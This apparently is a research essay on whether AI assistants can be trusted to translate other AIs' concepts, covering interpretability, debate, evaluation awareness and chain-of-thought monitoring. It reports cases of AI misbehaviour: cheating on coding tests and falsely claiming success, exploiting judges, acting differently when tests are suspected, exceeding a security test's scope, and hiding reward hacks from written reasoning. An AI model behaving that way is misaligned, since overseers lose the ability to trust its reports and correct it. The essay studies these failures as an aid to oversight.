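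Hewitt and colleagues accept the obvious objection that plain language may be able to describe any concept, but say that the description could be long and cumbersome. They ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of using the word, and being unable to form "houseboat". This makes their claim weaker than their title suggests, and brings it close to the disagreement between Wentworth and Yudkowsky, which was also about how long a translation would be.

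They also expect the gap to widen as machines outperform people, and give AlphaFold and AlphaGo as examples of superhuman performance. On this view, better models would not remove the need for new words.

The researchers added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the list for the new word, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. The training data were pairs of responses to prompts containing the new word, and in each pair the researchers wanted the model to prefer one response.

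The researchers used two of the new words to teach Gemma human concepts. One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the requirement with the ordinary word, but met it much more often with the new one. The other word was used to request variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. The new word raised this chance considerably.

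A third word went in the direction that ontology identification needs. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word, goodₘ, to stand for the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe with an "extremely goodₘ" answer, the result was effusive and richly worded. When they asked for an "extremely not goodₘ" answer, Gemma refused to give a recipe, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. On average, Gemma gave "extremely goodₘ" answers 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not goodₘ" answers 3.2.

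The experiment shows that a learned word can work in combinations that nobody trained, such as "not goodₘ". But it gives little support to the claim that people need new words. Gemma's scores came from asking about quality in ordinary language, and the researchers explained goodₘ with ordinary words such as "effusive". The difference in scores is modest, and a comparison with plain "good" would have been more informative than one with its opposite.

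A new word also names a concept without explaining it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Like the chess concepts the grandmasters studied, it would not by itself be enough to answer an ordinary question about the diamond in the vault.

### Neurons that people can read

In October 2026, Cammarata published strong evidence that existing words can describe many AI concepts. The evidence concerns *neuron poles*, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activations, which can mean different things. In the open model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only about 2–4% remain unexplained. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata now thinks the old pessimism about neurons came mostly from weak tools and flaws in the design of early networks.

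Many apparent mixtures have a history that explains them. Cammarata watched one neuron detect first the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

Other researchers reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computations can be described with as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their "John" neuron fits this because it adds the same word in two unrelated contexts. Tigges and colleagues could set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero while raising the model's prediction error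 by only 2.9%, so explanations can mostly leave those activations out.

These findings count against the pessimistic reading of the 2023 results, and against the view that the parts of a language model are mostly alien. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that detects the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these as related offshoots. Hewitt and colleagues could instead say the neuron detects titanicₘ, a machine concept that overlaps with the human one. Both descriptions fit the evidence, and people are good at finding a relation between two things once they know a neuron responds to both.

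The evidence also covers single neurons better than whole computations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, applied Tigges and colleagues' test to 23 open models of different sizes. It measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token to prevent its error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. An explanation of what a larger model is doing at any one moment would therefore have to cover many more neurons, even if each were easy to describe. ARC had similar trouble with the far smaller networks in AlgZoo.

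testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the original reasons for studying networks from the inside was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. A description that fits a neuron's activity on a large sample of ordinary text may say little about such situations.

### Why familiar descriptions win

Every planted secret in these tests was something people already had a name for: a word, a user's gender, an encoded instruction, a bias in reward models. This is unavoidable, because researchers can plant a property and grade the answer only if they have the concept themselves. The tests are good evidence that explainers can find human concepts in another model, including ones the model conceals, but they can't show how an explainer would handle a concept that no human has.

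Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly avoided this limit when they studied whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. Nobody can observe that belief directly, so the researchers changed things that should affect it, for instance by making the prompts more realistic. The verbalizer's output then mentioned suspicion less often or just as often as before. This method works only if people can predict what should raise or lower the quantity being measured, which they could not do for a concept they had never thought of.

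Scoring descriptions by prediction also creates a bias toward familiar concepts. Suppose a neuron tracks a property that has no human name but coincides with "legal text" on 95% of ordinary passages. An accurate description might take three pages of conditions, which a predicting model would apply with many mistakes. If its predictions were right 85% of the time, "legal text" would score higher. Researchers would then count the neuron as understood, and a search for better descriptions would keep choosing the familiar one whether or not the network used it. Reconstruction scores avoid this bias only because they barely depend on whether a description is true, as the experiment with false summaries showed.

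So a rising share of explained neurons could mean that a model's concepts are human, or only that they are close to human ones on the test text. Alien concepts, if there are any, might be in the 2–4% of neuron poles that Cammarata cannot yet explain, or in the 20–40% of variance that natural language autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They might equally be in neurons whose explanations score very well, in the few cases where the familiar description fails.

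## Checking a translation one could not have produced

An assistant's proposed translation could fail in just the few cases that matter, as a familiar description of a neuron can. Premise 3 of the deferral argument is that people will be able to catch such mistakes. Leike expected this because ideas are often easier to judge than to produce. Judging is plainly easier in some fields, most clearly in mathematics, even when the person checking could never have done the work.

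### Proofs that a computer can check

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a proof that a computer can check from beginning to end. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely without human help, in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but nobody has to read them. A program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which are the same whoever wrote the proof.

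In December 2026, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space (a space, often infinite-dimensional, with lengths and angles) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which three separately written proof-checking kernels accepted. The audit found no skipped steps and no axioms beyond Lean's usual ones.

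A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This was a serious concern here because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. A proof about Banach spaces would have passed all three kernels without settling the problem, so the auditors expanded every definition in the statement until they could see that it concerned Hilbert spaces.

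This remaining human task can be small. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also came with Lean proofs. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, to check that OpenAI put the results into Lean correctly, a person has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The statements use concepts that mathematicians already have, even if no reader could follow the steps of the proofs.

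### What a translation lacks

Before a kernel could check a translation, someone would have to state formally what makes a translation correct. ARC's Game of Life example allows this because the object D is defined as a particular pattern of cells. An assistant could prove that a reporter looks for this pattern and adds up the right probabilities. Christiano and colleagues have no such definition for world models in general, so writing the formal statement is a large part of the unsolved problem of ontology identification.

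If an assistant proposed a definition of correct translation, people would have to decide whether it captured what they meant. The auditors of Claude's proof could compare its statement with a definition of Hilbert space that mathematicians agree on, but people judging the proposed definition could compare it only with their intuitions about cases they already understand, such as the vault and the chair.

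Some work is easy to check without a formal statement because failure has visible effects. You can tell that an engine won't start without understanding its design. But if a reporter wrongly answers that the diamond is safe, nothing looks wrong as long as the cameras still show a diamond.

### Ten thousand agreements

A large number of correct answers can make a translation look well tested. To see how much they are worth, suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and that someone starts by thinking each equally likely to be correct. By Bayes' rule, each labelled case multiplies the odds of A against B by

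P(label | A is correct) / P(label | B is correct)

If A and B give the same answer in every case that people can label, this ratio is always 1, so the odds are still even after 10,000 cases. The labels have ruled out other candidates, but they can't help us choose between these two. A direct translator and a human simulator could be such a pair.

Testing works well if A and B differ in one labelled case in 100, because 300 random cases then have about a 95% chance of including at least one difference (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/p cases, where p is the share of labelled cases in which A and B differ. If they differ in one case in 1,000, testing requires about 3,000 cases, and if they never differ, no number is enough.

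An assistant could run A and B on a million unlabelled cases and pick out those in which they disagree, so people would not need to sample at random. This is easy and would show people what difference the choice makes. But someone would still have to label one of those cases correctly, and in the SmartVault they are the cases in which the footage would fool anyone.

Mistaken labels make matters worse. If people assume their labels are right 99% of the time, each case in which A and B differ multiplies the odds by 99 in favour of whichever candidate matches the label. A theft that fools the labellers is therefore as strong evidence for the human simulator as a correctly labelled theft is against it.

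### A guarantee from easy cases

An assistant might avoid the shortage of labels by finding a training method guaranteed to generalise correctly from easy cases. Some readers of ARC's report tried to work out what such a guarantee would imply. They imagined a method for training a reporter on labelled easy cases. The resulting reporter never answers "yes, the diamond is safe" when it isn't, although it may answer "no" when it is, and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones.

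People could apply this method repeatedly. Since the new "yes" must be right, they could add that case to the labelled ones and train another reporter, which would have to answer "yes" in another new case. If every round could start from a network that computes something useful for the next step, the process would stop only when the reporters together answered every case correctly.

That would include cases in which people have to decide how to extend a concept. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. Someone who had asked only whether the dog would be healthy would not want the answer "yes". A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. The difference depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds. The labels were only answers to factual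 questions, so it is hard to see how the method could have learned this difference from them.

The readers hoped to turn this puzzle into a proof that no such method can exist, but didn't find one. Commenters objected that the argument starts with questions that have clear answers and later moves to ones that don't. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in the unclear cases, and the process could stop after covering a large set of clear ones. That would be enough for narrow elicitation, so the objection seems mostly right to me. Part of the puzzle remains, because the method would need a way to determine where to stop, and the dog looks like a clear case to someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules.

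Labels alone cannot support such a guarantee. It must also rest on an assumption about how networks learn or represent things. People checking an assistant's work could ask it to state that assumption, and they might be able to test the assumption even if they couldn't follow the rest of the argument.

### Errors that reviewers would miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute make a broader case against relying on human review. They consider a plan like Leike's, with a succession of AI agents. Agent 0 helps produce an overall safety assessment of Agent 1, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps assess Agent 2, and so on.

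Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about research that looks convincing but contains an important mistake that nobody notices. They assume that the agents do not deliberately sabotage the research. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because people would then know that they had failed.

Such mistakes are most likely in fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people find it hard to define what a picture of a bus looks like, but they recognise one easily. In other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but in alignment, the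 first clear sign of a mistake might be the behaviour of a dangerous system that developers have already deployed.

Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI agents' errors may be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others, so the work can improve while the remaining errors become harder to find. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

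Their most relevant point for translation is that a solution for superintelligence might depend on concepts or ontologies that people don't share, in which case people could not follow the argument for it. To check an assistant's translation of another AI, people might first need a translation of the assistant's own reasoning.

Even correct papers can mislead when people combine them. Suppose ten papers all suggest that Agent 1 is not scheming. Each was certain to look reassuring if Agent 1 is not scheming, but had a 50% chance of looking reassuring if it is. Someone who starts from even odds and treats the papers as independent will put the probability of scheming at about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption and are right or wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as one paper, and the probability is about 33%.

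AI reviewers may not fix this, because they can share blind spots. *SLMJury (2026)* tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

There is good evidence that agents produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They add that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so these figures don't show that review fails. Their argument is also a stronger reason to distrust review than to avoid assistants, because people translating without assistants would have no more labels and no better definition of correctness.

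### Letting AIs argue

The usual reply is that AI systems can help with the checking. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge work too hard to judge unaided, and debate is the best-studied. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI writes a large change to a program and another claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step. They continue until they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. A human judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

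*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge might have to read. Suppose the debaters disagree about the output of a circuit with s two-input logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and three more bits for its output and two inputs. For a million gates, this comes to about 23 bits.

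The judge can settle the dispute because everyone agrees on what each gate should do. Debaters who disagree about what an AI's activations mean may have no agreed rule like this. They could divide the question very finely and still end with a small disagreement that is as hard to settle as the original.

The calculation also assumes that the second debater can find the faulty gate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report testing debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

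Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The honest debater can prove that it has smaller prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater denies this, claiming that no such factors lie below some number X and none lie above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge, because it looks so different from the honest proof. But as far as they could tell, they could make equally obscure arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those were much harder to tell from honest ones.

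They attribute part of the difficulty to concepts. Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their concepts allow a much shorter argument, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. An AI with concepts that people lack would be in a similar position. It might know that the diamond is gone but be unable to find the flaw in a long argument, made entirely in human terms, that the diamond is safe. Debate therefore works best where there is already a manageable argument in human concepts for what the AI knows, which is also where translation is easiest.

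*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes changing the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice must then choose one of Bob's probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of one half. Alice can't factor the number either, so she has no reliable way to show which estimate is wrong.

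Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using not much more computation than she does. But an honest Alice may lose. She can be sure of winning only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. If a correct translation had only unstable arguments in its favour, people using this method would reject it. That is safer than accepting a wrong translation, but it would leave them without a translation.

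An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors later found and fixed the error. A kernel could not have detected that the definition was the wrong one. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the method in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Bowkis and colleagues add that even small questions, such as how relevant an experiment is, can require difficult judgements. They also think existing methods lack a good way to combine answers that may all be wrong together.

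### How well judges do

Experiments have given debate some support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had judges choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror-image life, before and after reading an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5. The exchange was either a debate, in which two copies of Claude defended opposite statements, or a *consultancy*, in which one copy argued for one statement, which might be false.

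| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement among people is encouraging, partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. But even after a debate, people were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The best group method, which gave some judges' votes more weight than others, reached 65.3%.

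Persuasive style also affects judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate. In some debates, the researchers gave one side longer speeches, more jargon, hidden fallacies or a misleading early emphasis. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so style might sway judges less in an average debate. But an AI trained to win debates would be under pressure to find such manipulations.

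Debate can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems using scores from a weaker judge model. Without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its score rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers.

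In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge with longer and longer objections. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting its objections to 150 words, but acknowledge that the limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. A critic improved the judge's performance in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the second condition is worrying for translation. When a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can work through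 it, but there may be no such simple way to check a critic's claim that a pattern of activations means "a picture is covering the camera".

*Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyzes work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and concludes that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things that the models didn't. People are losing that advantage, and in a debate about an alien concept, the models would have it instead.

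The questions in these experiments all had answers that can be expressed in human concepts, as can the planted secrets in interpretability tests. The results therefore support using debate to check long or specialised arguments, but not yet to check facts that the debaters can represent only in concepts the judge lacks.

### Asking the same thing twice

People can look for contradictions without knowing the right answer. In their version of debate, Barnes and Christiano save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no record of what was said afterwards. A dishonest debater must therefore either decide every detail in advance, which gives the opponent specific claims to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

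People could test a reporter in a similar way, by asking separate copies of it where the diamond is, what is on the pedestal, and whether the owner could sell the diamond tomorrow. If the answers conflict, at least one must be false. This could expose many badly trained reporters, but not a good human simulator, which gives the answers that a person fooled by the footage would give. That person believes that the diamond is on the pedestal and that the owner could sell it, and those beliefs are consistent.

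Comparing reporters for different AIs has the same weakness. Suppose two separately trained predictors forecast the same footage but represent the vault using different concepts. Two human simulators would agree about the diamond, because both report what a person would conclude from the footage. Two direct translators might disagree if one predictor had missed the theft. Agreement could therefore be more common among bad reporters than good ones.

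### Predictions that could fail

A translation is easier to test when it predicts something that people can check later. If a reporter answers that the diamond is safe, someone can open the vault and examine the stone with an instrument. The inspection provides a reliable label for a case that people could not settle from the footage. If two translations disagree in one case in 100, 300 random inspections will probably reveal the difference. If inspectors can choose a case in which the translations disagree, one inspection may be enough.

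This check is limited by what the inspections can detect. A reporter trained on their results might learn to predict what inspectors would conclude, in which case it would be right about every theft they can detect but wrong about a fake good enough to pass their tests. Some inspections would also come too late. In ARC's example of an AI-built factory, people need to know before they let it run whether it will make killer drones.

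Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar limit on using predictions to train assistants. Developers might reward an assistant for predicting the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would also learn to design tests that reveal whether a model is honest. These predictions are easy to score, but if the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, skill at predicting their results may not carry over to designing tests that do.

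Experiments on the AI itself can sometimes go further, because they don't require anyone to know whether a theft has occurred. Suppose the predictor also forecasts the reading of a scale hidden under the pedestal, where people watching the footage can't see it. Removing a pattern from the predictor should lower the forecast weight if the pattern represents that the diamond is there, and leave it unchanged if the pattern represents only what viewers would believe.

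A pattern that represented any object of the right weight would also pass this test. To tell a diamond from a fake of the same weight, researchers would need another measurement, such as how quickly the stone conducts heat. They can design these experiments because they know how a real diamond differs from an imitation. With an unfamiliar concept, they would have to ask the assistant what to test.

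## Whether trusting the assistants already requires a translation

Someone who asks an assistant what to test has to trust it to name the measurement that would expose a bad translation, even if the translation is the assistant's own. Premise 4 of the deferral argument is that people will be able to trust assistants to do this. One objection is that this is circular, because people would already have to translate an assistant's concepts into human ones to find out whether it deserves trust.

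### The objection in steps

1. People should rely on a translation they can't check only if they trust the assistant that produced it.
2. To trust the assistant, they need to know what it believes and what it aims at.
3. The assistant has those beliefs and aims in its own concepts, so people need to have them put into human ones.
4. Putting an AI's beliefs and aims into human concepts is ontology identification.

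Therefore, people have to do ontology identification for the assistant before they can leave ontology identification to it.

Jenner stated steps 3 and 4 most clearly, in the discussion under the post that introduced τ. Jenner listed problems that turn out to involve ontology identification, including keeping an AI from becoming deceptive. Developers would want to know whether the AI is having certain kinds of thoughts, such as working out whether it could take over the world right now. To find out, they have to map its thoughts onto ones that people understand. Jenner was writing about AI systems in general, which include alignment assistants.

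Others have raised the same difficulty about alignment as a whole. Filan asked Leike what would be left for an assistant to do once people had aligned it. Carlsmith acknowledges that people who want to automate alignment research may first need to know what an aligned model looks like. Bowkis and colleagues come closest to raising the difficulty about translation when they warn that people may be unable to follow research that depends on concepts they don't share.

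Step 2 is the easiest to doubt. People understand how a calculator works and can check any answer by hand, so they can trust it without asking what it believes. They could do neither with an assistant that translates alien concepts. An assistant whose aims conflict with ours might also give us a translation that serves those aims. So we seem to need to know something about what the assistant believes and wants before we trust it, though perhaps not very much.

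### A circle or a regress

Suppose a traveller has one interpreter, the only person around who speaks both languages. If the traveller can judge the interpreter's honesty only by following conversations in the foreign language, the traveller needs the interpreter's help to get the only evidence that would justify trusting that help. But if a few words of the language are enough to catch a lying interpreter, the traveller can learn those words first and leave the rest to the interpreter.

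AI assistants could be like either of these cases. The assistant would probably be weaker than the AI it helps to translate, with more familiar concepts. People would also have less of it to translate. They might need to find out only whether it believes what it writes, whether it thinks anyone is watching, and what it is trying to achieve. If people can find this out without an assistant's help, the regress ends there, and the objection shows only that some translation has to come first. The objection defeats the deferral argument only if this first translation is about as hard as the whole problem.

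Trusting the assistants may already require a translation. Yudkowsky expected reflective concepts to diverge most, and an assistant's idea of an honest answer may be one of them. If so, people could find the concept "electron" inside an assistant long before they found "honest".

A commenter on Jenner's post suggested ending the regress differently, by leaving the problem to simulated humans. ARC feared human simulators because they make bad reporters, but developers can apparently train one without solving ontology identification, and a simulated person might be a good researcher. Developers would still have to make sure they had a real human simulator and not a hostile AI imitating one. The commenter thought this specific problem might be easier than the general one, which seems plausible. However, ARC's human simulator only has to predict what someone would conclude from some footage.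 Simulating the years of research that ontology identification may take is a much larger task, and training on short judgements might not produce a system that can do it.

The regress would also end if training gave the first assistants a correct translation by default. Another commenter compared ontology identification to the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. People rarely worry about these theorems in practice, because the real world is orderly and learning usually works. Jenner replied that people had seen countless cases of good generalization but nothing comparable for translation.

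The evidence has improved since then, at least for the first assistants. Cammarata's findings suggest that people could read much of what a language model represents. They don't show that anyone can find the model's aims, which may not correspond to any single neuron.

### Using assistants only where people can judge

If people can judge a piece of work for themselves, they don't have to trust whoever did it. Developers could therefore use an AI only for tasks where people's beliefs about the result are true, which makes the human simulator's translation good enough. Jenner accepts this as a legitimate way of dealing with ontology identification, but asks anyone who gives this answer to list the tasks, since people might disagree about whether human feedback is a safe guide to them.

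For translation research, one way to draw up the list is to ask what people would notice if the work were wrong.

| Task | What people would notice if it were wrong |
|---|---|
| Writing code to record activations | Errors, or results that another program doesn't reproduce |
| Fitting a probe for a known concept | Low accuracy on labelled cases it has not seen |
| Predicting what an inspection of the vault will find | A different finding |
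| Reporting on a theft that no viewer could notice | Nothing |
| Defining what makes a translation correct | Perhaps a clash with intuition, in cases people already understand |

Assistants could do the first three of these without people having to trust them much, and they already do a lot of that kind of work. The last two are why ontology identification is hard. Jenner also thought that asking whether someone has interpreted a neuron correctly is very similar to asking what makes a translation correct. So even routine interpretability research involves the question that people can't yet settle by looking at results.

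People also have to judge how the tasks fit together. Suppose an assistant runs 500 experiments and people find nothing wrong with any of them. They may still be unable to tell whether those were the right experiments to run, or whether the results together support the assistant's conclusion. If they leave that judgement to the assistant because each experiment looked sound, they are still trusting the assistant.

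*Preparing for Automated Alignment* predicts that handing research over to nearly human-level AI systems would be tempting, because it might seem fine at first and early successes would make it easy to become complacent. The essay proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI output without telling them, to see whether they notice. Its author now thinks most of that plan would not work in its original form.

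This way out does avoid the circle, but it leaves people with the two tasks in the table that they most wanted help with.

### Trust by track record

People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who doesn't understand an operation may still choose a surgeon because earlier patients recovered. An assistant could earn trust the same way, and nobody would have to translate anything.

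People trust experts for reasons besides a good record. Scientists depend on results that they don't have time to replicate, and the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that they can do so because they belong to a community whose members hold each other responsible. On Koskinen's view, people can rely on an AI system but can't trust it, because nobody can hold it accountable. This distinction matters less here, because developers need to know how an assistant will behave whether they trust it or only rely on it. They can retrain or withdraw an assistant that has misled them, but only if they find out that it has.

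A track record is useful when it is a good guide to behaviour people haven't seen. Surgeons usually can't tell which of their patients will end up in the statistics, but an AI system may be able to tell when it is being tested, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

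A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken a good record. Suppose a trustworthy assistant always behaves well, while an untrustworthy one behaves well whenever it suspects a test and badly in a tenth of the other cases. If the untrustworthy assistant never suspects a test, 38 good results in a row multiply the odds in favour of trust by about 55. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the same increase takes about 1,000 good results. If it always suspects a test, good results don't change the odds.

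This is a pessimistic way to use the 96%. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. If it suspects tests just as often during real work, its caution will carry over. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real work and behaves differently as a result.

Anthropic has tried to measure part of this. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to something it chose to do. The shares of transcripts that scored this high were:

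| Model | Score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the behaviour, or even in which direction. Without one, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results. What people would like to see is *evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model could then be highly aware of tests and still have an informative record.

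This measurement also depends on translation, because the investigator has to find the concept of a test inside the model. The investigator can do this because people have the concept too. So relying on a track record doesn't entirely avoid the circularity, but people may be able to do the translation it needs without trusting an assistant.

The difficulty has already come up with real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a security test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. Both explanations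 predict the same improvement, so the record alone can't show which is right.

A track record can also get worse after people have relied on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in security evaluations. Trust based on a track record should respond to new evidence in this way. Anthropic could revise its estimate because the behaviour left traces that people could recognise. A mistranslation of an alien concept might leave no such traces, in which case an assistant could keep a perfect record while giving wrong translations.

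### Reading what an assistant writes

Before they act, many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language as a *chain of thought*. If this text reliably showed what an assistant believed and intended, people could read it and skip the translation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Jenner co-wrote, calls reading the chain of thought a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety.

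An accident at Google shows one way a model's written reasoning can become a less reliable guide to what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied, by mistake, to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

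To see how this would look to an overseer, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model took | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts it mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |

An overseer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the model's output would conclude that the problem had shrunk by about a tenth, when it had grown by a quarter.

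In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, how often the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it. It doesn't show that the penalty made shortcuts more common, since that may have happened for other reasons. The run was also small, and Google didn't use it to train any model it released. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

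The result bears on step 2 of the objection. People who want to know what an assistant believes will be tempted to train it to write reassuring things, or at least not to write alarming ones. Such training can change what the assistant writes while its conduct stays the same or even gets worse. The same could happen to a reporter if its overseers rewarded it for answers they liked. Google could detect the change because it had a second source of evidence, the solutions themselves. If an assistant's translation is the only evidence about an alien concept, people have nothing to compare it with.

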